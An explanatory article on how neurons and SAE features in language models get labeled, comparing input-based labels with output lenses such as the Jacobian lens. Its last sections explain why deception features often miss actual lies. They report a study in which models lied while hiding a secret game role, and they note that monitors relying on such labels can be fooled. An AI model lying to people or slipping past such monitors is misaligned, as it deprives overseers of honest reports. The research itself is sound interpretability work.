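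Patterns missing from a neuron's top examples may still be useful to the model. For example, three neurons in one layer all fire on "social security", but each also fires on many other inputs, possibly more strongly. These other inputs differ between neurons, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. A later layer could therefore recognize the phrase by adding the three activations, even if the phrase never appeared among any neuron's top examples.

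A label can also be too narrow because the researcher looked at only one kind of input. Using data about people and their occupations, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fired on the names of athletes in particular sports. They then calculated each neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary. Most of the "athlete" neurons responded to anything connected with their sport, including its players' names. The exception was the hockey neuron, which seemed to be about Canada.

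Another neuron identified the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly in the probe's test data. But by raw count, fewer than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. The test didn't reveal this because it compared titles with random other tokens, very few of which belong to headings.

Averages and random samples, by contrast, will miss a pattern that is rare enough, as Gurnee and colleagues point out. To rule out such a pattern for a neuron that seems to represent French, they recommend reading its top examples in collections of text that should contain hardly any French.

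### Inputs that fit the label but don't activate the unit

Text that doesn't activate a unit cannot appear among its top examples, however well it fits the label, so the top examples contain no evidence about the label's precision. Suppose the dataset in the chess example contains 5,000 tokens of chess commentary and the unit fires on only 500 of them, perhaps because it responds only to opening moves. The precision of "chess" is then 10%, yet all the top twenty examples are about chess. Researchers who test the label only on top examples will also miss its low precision.

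Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron of this kind in the largest Pythia model when they searched for neurons that respond to verbs. It fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or on participles in certain grammatical roles. Anyone who took its inactivity as a sign that a sentence contained no verb would be wrong about many passive sentences. Similarly, many neurons that respond to a programming language don't fire inside comments, even though comments are part of the code.

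The search for passive verbs found a neuron that is nearly the reverse case. It fires on every passive verb, but also on neighboring prepositions and on some participles that aren't part of a passive verb. The label "passive verbs" therefore has high precision and low recall. (Gurnee and colleagues use the terms the other way round, because they treat the neuron as a prediction of the concept.) Neither neuron matches a category from a grammar book, so a short label drawn from those categories will be partly wrong.

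### Context that the labeler didn't see

If a neuron responds to something several paragraphs back, OpenAI's 64-token excerpts could not have contained it, and GPT-4 had no way of knowing.

Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model that fires on the word "return" in code written in Go, but not in other programming languages that use the same word. Someone who saw the token with only a few words around it might well label the neuron "return" and miss that it is specific to Go. Averaging the activation for each token would also hide the difference, because the average for "return" combines all the languages.

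*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) gives evidence that context matters even in the first layer, where a neuron's input is closest to the token itself. It examines attention heads in GPT-2 Small that spread their attention broadly over the text and depend little on its exact content. Together, several of these heads give the next stage of the model a rough summary of the surrounding text, which the study used to find first-layer neurons that are sensitive to context.

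A neuron in this kind of model can't respond to the words after the token, because the model hasn't processed them yet. But the neuron may help predict them, in which case the next word is the best clue to its role. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also seemed to activate in some unrelated contexts. In many of these, the next word was "boat". The software had treated them as unrelated because it used only the text before the token.

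### Giving a unit several labels

When a label covers only one of the patterns that activate a neuron, researchers can add more labels. Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, such as "dog" and "pet". They fit the weights to the neuron's activation on every image in their training set, so the description reflects weak activations as well as strong ones. For the last group of layers in ResNet-50, the average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.38, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect. On a stricter test, in which the predictions replaced the real activations inside the model, the weighted sums scored only 0.07 out of 1 and CLIP-Dissect's labels scored 0.02.

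PRISM, which Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, designed for language models, works in three steps:

1. It ranks 512-token excerpts of web text by the unit's average activation and draws 1,000 of them, evenly spaced, from the top 1%.
2. It turns each excerpt into a vector that reflects its meaning and sorts the vectors into five clusters.
3. It gives a language model the 20 strongest excerpts from each cluster, with the most active words marked, and asks for a label.

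Whether this would uncover the recipes in the chess example depends on how often the unit fires. If it fired in 10,000 of a million excerpts, the top 1% would include every firing, and about 950 of the 1,000 excerpts would be recipes. If it fired in all of them, the top 1% would contain only its strongest firings, and PRISM might return five labels for chess. PRISM also ignores negative activations, so it could not have explained the "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe.

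To test a label, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts that fit it, then compared the unit's activation on these with its activation on 1,000 random texts. The score is the probability that a text written for the label activates the unit more than a random text does, so a useless label should get about 0.5. The table gives the results for 60 neurons from GPT-2 XL.

| Labels tested | Best label for each neuron | Average label |
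|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's single label | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| PRISM, one label | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| PRISM, three labels | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| PRISM, five labels | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| PRISM, ten labels | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Five PRISM labels taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

In the main comparison, PRISM scored 0.85 and OpenAI's method scored 0.64. About half of that gain remained when PRISM wrote only one label, so that half came from something other than writing multiple labels, such as the choice of excerpts or a newer language model. The scoring may also have favored PRISM, because PRISM selects excerpts by the same average activation that the test uses, whereas OpenAI's labels describe activations on single tokens.

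The rest of the gain comes from taking the best of five scores, which would help even if the labels were meaningless. In the last row of the table, the best of five labels borrowed from other neurons scored 0.65, as high as OpenAI's real ones. PRISM beat borrowed labels by 0.23 with one label (0.75 against 0.52) and by 0.20 with five (0.85 against 0.65). The drop from 0.23 to 0.20 means little with only 60 neurons, but there is no sign here that extra labels improved the description.

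The test also can't show whether extra labels raise recall, as they are meant to, because it checks each label separately and doesn't measure what share of a neuron's firings the five cover together. The same limitation affects an experiment in which Kopf and colleagues drew excerpts from lower parts of the activation range. Labels from the bottom quarter averaged 0.53, no better than borrowed ones, but a correct description of texts that barely activate a neuron should score badly on a test that rewards high activation.

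Results for other units were weaker. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PRISM's labels averaged 0.52, or 0.71 counting only the best label for each neuron, compared with 0.55 for the labels of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. For SAE features, even the best of PRISM's five labels showed no clear gain, tying with theirs at 0.57 on GPT-2 Small and scoring slightly lower on Gemma 2, at 0.54 against 0.58.

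*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) clusters descriptions instead of texts. GPT-4o reads a neuron's top activating examples, taken from chat logs and web pages, and describes every pattern it finds. It then splits this description into single conditions, and a clustering algorithm groups similar ones. For each group, GPT-4o rewrites one representative condition for up to five rounds, proposing eight versions per round and keeping the one that best predicts the neuron's activations.

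The number of labels per neuron isn't fixed in advance, and it averaged between 4.5 and 5.5 in Llama-3.1-8B but only between 2.2 and 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These figures are for the 200 neurons that fired most often in each of four layers, and those neurons may well have more patterns than most. The rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama. Some of that gain may come from keeping the best of up to 40 versions.

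Liu and colleagues conclude that NeuronScope outperforms methods that write one label in a single pass. However, they report scores only for NeuronScope with and without the rewriting. They compare it with an existing method, the one behind Transluce's labels, only through side-by-side examples, which don't clearly favor NeuronScope. For one neuron, the older label lists Corvallis, Fort Collins, Rolla, Pullman and other American university towns. NeuronScope gives three labels: the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. These look more like three guesses at how broad one pattern is than labels for three separate patterns.

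Clustering can also lose a pattern that was in the evidence. In an example that Liu and colleagues present in full, GPT-4o first observes that a neuron responds to words like "Calculate" and "Compute". The six final labels cover comment signs, plus signs and faulty or unfinished code, but not calculation.

Neither method recovers the words after the token. Both methods instruct the language model that its description cannot depend on later words. This is correct, since later words cannot affect the neuron's activation, but it would lead the model to overlook the "boat" that follows in Cammarata's example.

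## When do a neuron's top output tokens give the wrong name?

An output-based label avoids the problems of datasets and top examples because the list of promoted tokens comes from the model's weights alone. These lists are often informative. In Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, researchers found neurons whose lists pointed to "dog" and "California", and setting those neurons' activations to chosen values changed how likely the model was to produce the concept.

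Vocabulary projection shows how a neuron would affect the next token if its activation were positive and no later layer reacted to its output. If either condition fails, the top tokens can suggest a name that has little to do with what the neuron does.

### Negative activations reverse the list

The invented neuron from the first section had the list "Paris" (1.5), "France" (1), "museum" (0.5) and "butter" (−0.5). Its activation at the end of "We bought tickets for the Louvre" was 5.7. If the residual stream at the end of "She spread the toast with" is (0, 1, 2), the gate dot product is 1, which SiLU turns into 0.73, and the input dot product is −2, so the activation is about −1.5. The table shows the neuron's effect in both sentences, assuming each of the four tokens had a probability of 25% before the neuron acted.

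| Token | Score in the list | Added after "Louvre" | New probability | Added after "toast with" | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1.5 | 8.6 | 94.3% | −2.2 | 3.8% |
| France | 1 | 5.7 | 5.4% | −1.5 | 8.0% |
| museum | 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.3% | −0.7 | 16.6% |
| butter | −0.5 | −2.9 | under 0.1% | 0.7 | 71.6% |

In the sentence about toast, the neuron labeled "Paris and France" makes both tokens less likely and "butter" much more likely. In the sentence about the Louvre, the label fits "Paris" but not "France". The neuron adds 5.7 to the score of "France", but the token's probability falls from 25% to 5.4% because the score of "Paris" rises more. Probabilities depend on the differences between scores, so a token near the top of the neuron's list can still become less likely.

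The "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is a real example of negative firing. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative. When the gate is nearly shut, the SiLU factor never falls below about −0.28, so the neuron's positive activations will usually be weak. Someone who read its top output tokens would therefore be looking at tokens that it mostly suppresses.

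The neuron's input-based label, which comes from Transluce's collection and leaves out John, fails for another reason. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the collection's descriptions are about as good as a human expert's on automated measures. But a labeler who compares a text about password cracking with one about the fourth Gospel will probably see two unrelated topics, so the neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs even though it has one simple effect on the output.

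Reading the list from the bottom would fix the label for this neuron. A neuron that fires strongly in both directions needs two labels, one for each end of its list. This may be common, since Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence at the two extremes of their activation range. To know which end matters, a researcher has to record the sign of the activations on a dataset of real text, which vocabulary projection was supposed to make unnecessary.

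### Neurons with nothing at the top of the list

Some neurons mainly suppress tokens even when their activation is positive. Suppose that in a neuron's list, "Tuesday" has a value of −3 and every other token has a value between −0.1 and 0.1. The only informative entry is then at the bottom of the list, and the top 30 are whichever tokens happen to come closest to 0.1. A determined reader may still find a theme in those 30, as the graduate students did in lists from random vectors.

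A ranking hides this because it omits the scores. The LessWrong post *Exploring vocabulary alignment of neurons in Llama 3.2 1B* reports the dot products between neurons' weights and the vectors for individual tokens. One neuron's closest matches are forms of the word "coming", with values up to 0.312. Another's are "hazi", "unders" and "Lak", none above 0.080. The post proposes using the largest dot product to measure a neuron's alignment with the vocabulary. A researcher using this measure would have reason not to name the second neuron after "hazi", but would also dismiss the "Tuesday" neuron, whose largest score is only 0.1.

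Entropy neurons change how confident the model is without favoring any particular token much. (Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution is spread.) Their output vectors are unusually long but lie almost entirely in directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero. They change the model's confidence through the rescaling step just before that matrix.

Suppose the final residual stream is (3, 4, 0), the rescaling brings every vector to length 5, and the vocabulary has two tokens with output rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The vector already has length 5, so the scores are 3 and 4 and the probabilities are 27% and 73%. An entropy neuron then adds 12 to the third number. The new vector, (3, 4, 12), has length 13, and the rescaling shrinks it to about (1.2, 1.5, 4.6). The probabilities become roughly 40% and 60%, so the prediction is less certain but the tokens keep the same order.

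Vocabulary projection would give this neuron a score of zero for both tokens. In a real model the scores are tiny but not exactly zero, so sorting them still produces a list of top 30 tokens, and any name based on that list would be meaningless. Researchers have found entropy neurons in a range of models with up to 7 billion parameters. In one case study, these neurons adjusted the model's confidence while it repeated a passage from earlier in the text.

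The same research identified token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. This moves the model's prediction toward or away from the overall frequency distribution of tokens. Such a neuron's top tokens would be either very common or very rare, so a reader might label it "function words" or "gibberish", although it affects the whole vocabulary.

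### Later layers change what a neuron wrote

Researchers call vocabulary projection the logit lens when they apply it to the whole residual stream at some layer. *J-Space*, an explainer published on Hugging Face, points out that this shows which token the model would produce if all later layers added nothing. That assumption is safe for a neuron in the last layer, but dozens of later layers can act on the output of a neuron in the second.

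Suppose the "Paris and France" neuron is in an early layer, and whenever the third number of the residual stream rises by 1, later layers add 2 to the first number and subtract 1 from the second. The neuron writes (0, 0.5, 1), but its contribution by the end of the model is (2, −0.5, 1). The scores are now 2.5 for "museum", 2 for "France" and 0.5 for both "Paris" and "butter". The plain list still has "Paris" at the top, although "museum" gains the most.

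According to the documentation of the *Tuned Lens* software, representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from one layer to the next. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) call the logit lens "often brittle" and correct it by training a translator for each layer. Each translator multiplies the residual stream by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector, with both trained to bring the resulting prediction as close as possible to the model's final output. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens.

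A translator trained to predict the model's output may learn to connect a direction in the residual stream with the token "museum" even if the direction usually accompanies that token without causing it. Its predictions therefore don't quite measure a neuron's effect on the output. It's also unclear how much a direction's meaning changes between layers, since Shone and Dunlap found that it stays roughly the same across most of them.

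### Testing labels on both inputs and outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of input-based and output-based labels. They used three methods:

- MaxAct is the standard method of labeling a unit from its top activating examples. For the SAE features, the team took existing labels of this kind from Neuronpedia.
- VocabProj gives the language model the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens from vocabulary projection.
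- TokenChange runs the model on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each, then runs it again with the unit's activation fixed at a high value. The language model sees the 20 tokens whose average scores rose most and the 20 whose scores fell most.

The team applied these to 12,160 units: 4,160 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1-8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, and 2,560 MLP neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (80 per layer). For the neurons, they also tested Transluce's labels, which they call MaxAct++.

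In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads a label and writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. Each sentence's score is the unit's highest activation on any token in it. The label passes if the first five sentences have a higher average score than the other five, by any margin. For a neuron, a meaningless label should pass about half the time.

In the output test, the team raises the unit's activation and lets the model continue three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at four strengths, producing 12 short texts. They do the same for two other units chosen at random. They choose the strengths so that each unit changes the model's next-token probabilities by a similar amount. GPT-4o mini then reads the label and picks the set of texts that matches it best, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

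| Method | Input test, neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Output test, residual stream features in Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 85.6% | 49.2% |
| MaxAct++ (Transluce's labels) | 89.8% | not applicable |
| VocabProj | 71.2% | 56.5% |
| TokenChange | 74.0% | 54.9% |

Each column covers a different kind of unit, so the relevant comparison is between methods within a column. In every model and for every type of unit, MaxAct scored higher than the two output-based methods on the input test and lower on the output test. Some gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points. The collection that contains the John neuron's label scored highest on the input test, as expected for labels selected by simulation score, but that did not help with the John neuron.

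Combining all three methods usually worked better than using any one of them. For Gemma-2, the combinations gained 6 to 10 points over the best single method on both tests. The exception was the input test for the Llama neurons, where Transluce's labels stayed ahead. On that test, giving the language model the TokenChange lists along with the top activating examples raised the score only slightly, from 85.6% for examples alone to 87.2%.

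Combined labels that the language model wrote after seeing all the evidence generally did better on inputs, and those made by stringing separate labels together generally did better on outputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer, more informative description makes Gemini more likely to write a sentence with at least one activating token, while a concise one is easier for the judge to match to a set of texts. Some differences between methods may therefore reflect how the labels were written rather than how accurate they were.

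As expected, VocabProj did worse on the output test in early layers than in later ones. TokenChange should have an advantage in early layers because it runs the whole model and so includes the later layers' responses. Averaged over all layers of Gemma-2, though, TokenChange scored no better than VocabProj, given the 2.2-point margin of error on each score, so later layers are evidently not the only source of error.

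Results were also weaker for neurons and for SAE features of the MLP layers. Their best scores on the output test were 45% to 50%, compared with about 66% for features of the residual stream. The team's explanation is that each MLP layer changes the residual stream gradually, which may make its units harder to steer. The sign problem may also lower the scores for neurons. The test always forces the activation to a high value, which for the John neuron would push the model away from "John", so the correct label would fail. The labels may also confuse promotion with suppression, because VocabProj and TokenChange use tokens from both ends of the list and the team did not distinguish between the two ends.

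### War in the business pages

The output test applies the same steering at every token, so it favors labels that ignore context. The feature that fires on business text promotes words about war, as in "trade war". If someone forces it on after "I think", the model will probably write about war, and the label "war" will pass. But a researcher who searched for "war" to find where the model processes military conflict would instead find a feature that responds to takeover bids.

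Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input-based (MaxAct) and output-based (VocabProj) labels for 100 SAE features from Gemma-2. The labels were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the output-based label was a more general version of the input-based one, and in another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature had the input-based label "References to political events and milestones", while its promoted tokens were about days, weeks and months. In the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation. The sample included only labels that had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among features in general.

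A feature's promoted tokens can also help find inputs that activate it. The team took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as "dead" because no text in its dataset had activated them. They made 1,600 prompts for each feature from its output-based labels and token lists. At least one prompt worked for 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in the MLP layers. In nearly three-quarters of these successes, a start marker followed by a single listed token was enough. With so many attempts per feature, some successes may be luck, and estimating how many would require a comparison with random tokens.

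Labeling tools have begun to combine the two kinds of evidence. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* method shows the language model 24 tokens of text around each maximum activation, along with the unit's top ten output tokens. This would be enough to reveal the connection between business and war, but not "John", because the relevant tokens for that neuron are at the bottom of its list.

### How the Jacobian lens accounts for later layers

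Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens estimates how a change in the residual stream would affect the model's output, whereas the tuned lens is trained to predict that output.

The calculation starts with a layer $\ell$ and a token at position $t$ in some prompt. If one number in the residual stream there changed slightly, every number in the final layer's vector might change in response, both at that token and at all later ones. The table of these responses is a matrix called the Jacobian. The team computes it for many positions in 1,000 prompts and takes the average:

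$$J_\ell=\text{average of }\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\quad\text{over prompts, positions } t \text{ and positions } t'\ge t$$

where $h$ is the residual stream. To read a neuron's output vector through the lens, a researcher multiplies it by this matrix before applying the output matrix. Leaving out the rescaling, the list of scores is

$$s=W_U\,J_\ell\,w_{out}$$

In the invented model, the later layers' response to the third number corresponds to

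$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&2\\0&1&-1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this matrix by (0, 0.5, 1) gives (2, −0.5, 1), so the J-lens correctly ranks "museum" first. The 1s on the diagonal come from the residual stream, which carries the neuron's original output forward unchanged. If later layers didn't respond to that output, only those 1s would remain, and the J-lens would give the same list as plain vocabulary projection.

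Shone and Dunlap use the J-lens to read neurons' output vectors. To choose neurons for practical tasks in the second part of their work, they combine its token lists with top activating examples and automated descriptions.

### What the lens still gets wrong

The J-lens averages over contexts because a single prompt would mix up what a direction generally leads the model to output with how the model uses it in that prompt. But the average may not describe any one context well. Suppose the later layers of the invented model respond twice as strongly in half of all texts and not at all in the other half. The average matrix is the same as before, so the lens still ranks "museum" first, even though the neuron promotes "Paris" in the texts where the later layers don't respond.

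A Jacobian also describes the effect of small changes, but neurons matter most when their activations are large. Doubling a large activation doesn't necessarily double its effect, because gates in later layers may already be fully open or shut.

The J-lens list covers later tokens as well as the next one, so a label of "museum" could mean that the neuron makes the word more likely several sentences later. This gives the label a broader meaning than an ordinary output-based label has. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tried a version that counts only the current position and found qualitatively similar results.

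Negative firing is still a problem with the J-lens, because reversing the sign of the neuron's contribution also reverses the J-lens's list of tokens. The J-lens doesn't help with entropy neurons either, because they act through the final rescaling, which comes after the part of the model that the Jacobian covers. The basic lens has no entry for a concept that takes more than one token.

The J-lens also has difficulty with early layers, where plain projection is least reliable. In roughly the first third of the model, the lists it produces are noisy and mostly unreadable. These layers may contain little that the model could put into words, or errors may build up as the calculation works backward through dozens of layers.

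### The R-lens and the J++ lens

The post *R-lens: making J-lens more faithful on early layers* favors the second explanation. Its R-lens makes three changes to the backward calculation, all designed to stop errors from growing:

- It treats the divisor in each rescaling step as a constant.
- It treats SiLU as multiplication by a constant, holding the factor $1/(1+e^{-z})$ fixed. At $z=-2$ the true slope is −0.09, but the R-lens uses 0.12, so the two differ even in sign.
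- It splits the credit for a product between its factors. If a neuron multiplies 3 by 4, each factor times its own derivative is 12, which adds up to 24 for an output of 12. The R-lens halves both.

With these modifications, the result is no longer the true effect of a small change, so tests have to justify the R-lens. The post used prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such as "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", and checked whether a word for that step appeared among each lens's top ten tokens. At the word "sushi", the R-lens showed "Japan" by layer 2 and the J-lens only at layer 14. At "Verona", "Italy" was the R-lens's top token around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. The R-lens's lists in early layers also contained far fewer "trash tokens", the post's name for incoherent or irrelevant entries.

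More readable lists aren't necessarily more accurate, as the random directions in BERT showed. The post therefore includes an ablation experiment on 30 two-step questions. For each question, the experiment removed the direction that a lens assigned to the intermediate answer and sampled the model's response eight times before and after. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens's directions reduced accuracy much more than removing those of the J-lens or the logit lens. This is good evidence that the R-lens finds directions that the models' answers depend on.

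The advantage grew with model size, and the smallest models showed none. Size may also matter for the original J-lens. *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* tested whether each lens could recover the model's own top prediction for the next token on 60 new prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested. That token's median rank was in the thousands at early layers in the J-lens, but always between 1 and 43 in the logit lens. The test is somewhat unfair to the J-lens, which averages over later tokens rather than targeting only the next one, and the replication fitted it on far fewer text samples than Anthropic used. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside replication on the much larger Qwen 3.6 27B, found the J-lens useful but limited. For labeling neurons in GPT-2, plain projection may still be the better choice.

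Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) announced the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates* in October. The J-lens gives every token position equal weight, but some positions produce very noisy Jacobians that spoil the average. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines them using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor results. The method also includes the R-lens's changes and filters spurious tokens out of the final list. In tests the team calls preliminary, it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

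The clusters don't make the lens sensitive to context, because the combined result is still one matrix per layer. In the invented model, the lens would still produce a single list for texts where the neuron promotes "museum" and texts where it promotes "Paris". Filtering could also mislead researchers who label neurons, because an incoherent list is a sign that a neuron may have no namable effect on the output, and removing the incoherent tokens could hide that sign.

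The tests of the R-lens also measured how well a lens decodes the whole residual stream, to which thousands of neurons contribute. A lens can decode "Japan" from the residual stream in layer 2 and still misrank the tokens for an individual neuron in that layer. New lenses have also appeared quickly, and *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) organizes them in a family tree. A neuron's output-based label can now depend on the choice of lens, much as its input-based label depends on the choice of dataset.

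## What happens when a concept has no characteristic word?

All the lenses in the previous section describe a direction by ranking tokens. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) explains that the Jacobian lens, for instance, amounts to a set of vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. Ranking tokens works well for a concept like "Paris", which has a word that usually appears when the concept is relevant.

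Deception has no characteristic word. If a customer-service model writes "Your parcel left on Monday" after seeing a record that the parcel is still in the warehouse, it is lying. An honest model would use the same five words about a parcel that had left. A model that suspects it is being tested may also give the same answer as one that doesn't, and a command that deletes old files may be maintenance or sabotage.

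The words that name concepts like deception mostly occur in texts about those concepts. "Deceive" appears in novels, court reports and articles on AI safety, but someone who is lying has good reason to avoid it. The usual datasets also consist mostly of text that people wrote, so they contain few or no examples of the model itself lying.

This matters more as models do more without writing down their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

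### Two opposite errors

A researcher who relies on tokens may find a unit that detects talk of lying, label it "deception" and expect it to fire when the model lies. The researcher may also make the opposite error, seeing a unit that tracks something abstract and dismissing it as noise because its token lists contain only commas and common words. The table gives two invented examples of each error.

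| What the unit tracks | Tokens the researcher sees | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk of lying in novels and court reports | "lied", "betrayed", "fraud" | "deception" | The unit is silent when the model lies about the parcel |
| Mentions of exams and quizzes | "exam", "test", "grade" | "awareness of being tested" | The unit fires when a student asks for help with revision, but not when the model suspects that a scenario is staged |
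| Claims that the model has evidence against | "on", "Monday", "the" | "noise" | Nobody monitors the unit that could reveal the lie |
| A word that the model plans to use later | line breaks and commas | "punctuation" | Researchers miss the planning |

One model could contain all four units. An auditor who monitored only the unit labeled "deception" would see no activity during the lie about the parcel and might conclude the model was being honest.

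### Do "deception" features fire when a model lies?

In May 2024, Anthropic published SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including some for lying and deception. It cautioned against reading too much into their existence, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether such features fire during actual lies. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which some players hide which side they are on. A made-up transcript puts the model in round 6 as the secret leader of one faction, and the other players demand to know its allegiance. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and a truthful answer would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once, though some played only a couple of games.

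The team then looked at features from GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, whose labels came from a language model. Four features had labels that seemed to fit:

- "deception and betrayal"
- "deception and manipulation"
- "falsehoods in political speech"
- "misinformation in news contexts"

All four were inactive in most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions fired reliably.

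These results are preliminary, and the main text gives no firing rates. The secrecy feature may also have responded to the transcript's subject, hidden roles, rather than to the lie. To tell which, the team would have needed to measure the feature's activation on the same transcript with a truthful answer. Still, one would expect this pattern if the other four features detect writing about deception in politics, news and personal relationships.

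In a second experiment, the team steered Llama 3.3 70B. They turned deception-related features up, and also down as far as the software allowed, but the model kept claiming to be a "Snail" when it was the secret "Slugmaster". Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas. This contrast suggests that the features control what the model talks about more than whether it tells the truth. But the steering test is weak evidence about deception, because turning down a feature that is barely active may change little, and there is no reason to expect turning deception up to stop a model from lying.

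DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave Llama models 149 prompts about insider trading and compared SAE activations when the model made the illegal trade with those when it refused. The two groups formed visibly separate clusters. The features that differed most had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns", which nobody searching for deception would have chosen. However, the groups probably also differed in wording, and making an illegal trade isn't the same as lying about it. The activations therefore contain useful information, but possibly none of it is about deception.

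### Features that respond to the word "morally"

A cleaner test changes the word and the concept separately. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) did this for morality in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They began with the usual search for SAE features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. Their moral prompts ended in "is morally", as in "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". A feature that fires on such a prompt could be responding to the moral question, to any judgment of conduct, or to the word "morally".

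They wrote pairs of short phrases to separate these possibilities. The phrases in each pair differ in only a few tokens, and one version is better than the other. The difference was moral in 80 pairs and concerned another kind of norm, such as prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence, in 107. In the other 40, nobody's conduct was judged. Five annotators who didn't know the categories confirmed them, giving the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 3 and the pairs about other norms 0.2. Each phrase appeared both with and without the word "morally" at the end.

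The supposedly moral features responded mostly to "morally" or "ethically", and much less to what the phrase was about. The team also compared the number of features that could distinguish moral pairs from pairs about other norms with the number that could distinguish one of those other norms from another. The moral count was higher in 12 of 14 SAEs when the prompt included "morally", but in only three when it didn't.

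Yet the models distinguish moral questions from others. When the prompt ended in "is a matter of", every model gave the annotators' standard the highest probability 81% to 92% of the time. The team then used the Jacobian lens to find the direction associated with moral words and removed it from the residual stream. In seven of the eight models tested this way, the preference for the better version of a moral pair fell by 2% to 11%, and preferences on the other pairs fell less or not at all. The models therefore represent the moral category and use it somewhat, but a researcher who monitored the "moral" features would mainly be tracking the word.

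The team had also identified some attention heads as moral. Copying these heads' output between the two versions of a pair changed the model's judgment, but the heads contributed as much to judgments of rudeness or risk as to moral ones. Unlike with the features, where the label "moral" was wrong, here it was too narrow.

### Can a few inserted words imitate reasoning?

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about reasoning features. Researchers usually find these by comparing ordinary text with text in which a model works through a problem, then picking the features whose activations differ most. But written reasoning has its own vocabulary, such as "wait", "but" and "let", so this method would easily pick a feature that detects "wait".

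The team used two collections of written reasoning, one on difficult mathematics and one on general questions, and took ordinary web text for comparison. For each feature, they recorded the highest activation in each 64-token excerpt and calculated

$$d=\frac{\text{mean on reasoning text}-\text{mean on ordinary text}}{\text{standard deviation within the two groups}}$$

They kept the 100 features with the largest $d$, found the tokens that activated each one most, and inserted a few of these tokens into the ordinary text. They tried putting three tokens at the start, spreading them through the text, and replacing random words with them. They also inserted short phrases. They then recalculated $d$, comparing the altered text with the original.

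Across all 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the insertions significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, though some of these increases were small. The table combines the results for the team's three main models, which account for 14 of the combinations and 1,400 features (counting a feature twice if it was chosen on both datasets).

| Effect of the inserted tokens | $d$ | Features | Share |
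|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 614 | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 | 18% |
| Negligible | below 0.2, or not significant | 364 | 26% |

These shares somewhat favor the team's hypothesis, because each feature is classified by whichever kind of insertion worked best. But the effect is still large. The average $d$ between real reasoning and ordinary text ranged from 0.675 to 1.043 in these combinations, while inserting tokens produced averages from 0.521 to 1.471. A few words inserted into an unrelated text could therefore raise the features' activations about as much as a passage of actual reasoning.

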